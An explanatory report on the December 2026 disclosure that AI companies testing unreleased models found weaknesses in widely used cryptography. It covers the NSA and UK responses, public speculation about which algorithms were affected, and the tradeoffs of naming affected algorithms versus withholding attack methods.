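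On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the main US codebreaking agency, and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and didn't identify the companies or the algorithms.

The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to remove several older methods but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary measure.

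Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

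There were good reasons to give a public warning. A replacement for the weak methods already exists, but a huge number of organisations must install it themselves, and nobody can warn them all privately. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, so others might too. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, so a delay exposes today's messages even if nobody can read them yet. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought forward their own switch, which was several years away, to the first half of 2027. By the break-even condition for hints, a warning that halves the time organisations take to switch lowers the risk unless it also makes attackers more than twice as fast.

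Officials did not name the algorithms, but outsiders began guessing the same day. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common way to secure web traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. He considered RSA a possible stopgap. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Organisations that couldn't switch immediately therefore had conflicting advice on whether to use RSA in the meantime.

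Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the lack of official detail led people to panic. He worries that organisations will rush the change without enough planning and take important systems offline. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the week's conflicting warnings also unsettled markets.

Officials could probably have named the affected algorithms on 2 December without helping attackers much more than Valsorda's analysis did that day. Attackers would have learned that his guess was right, and rival labs could have used their own models on the problem, but defenders would also have learned which stopgaps were safe. The method of attack is more important to withhold, because attackers who know that an algorithm is weak still need the mathematics to break it. With prompt injections, a finder usually has much less to withhold.
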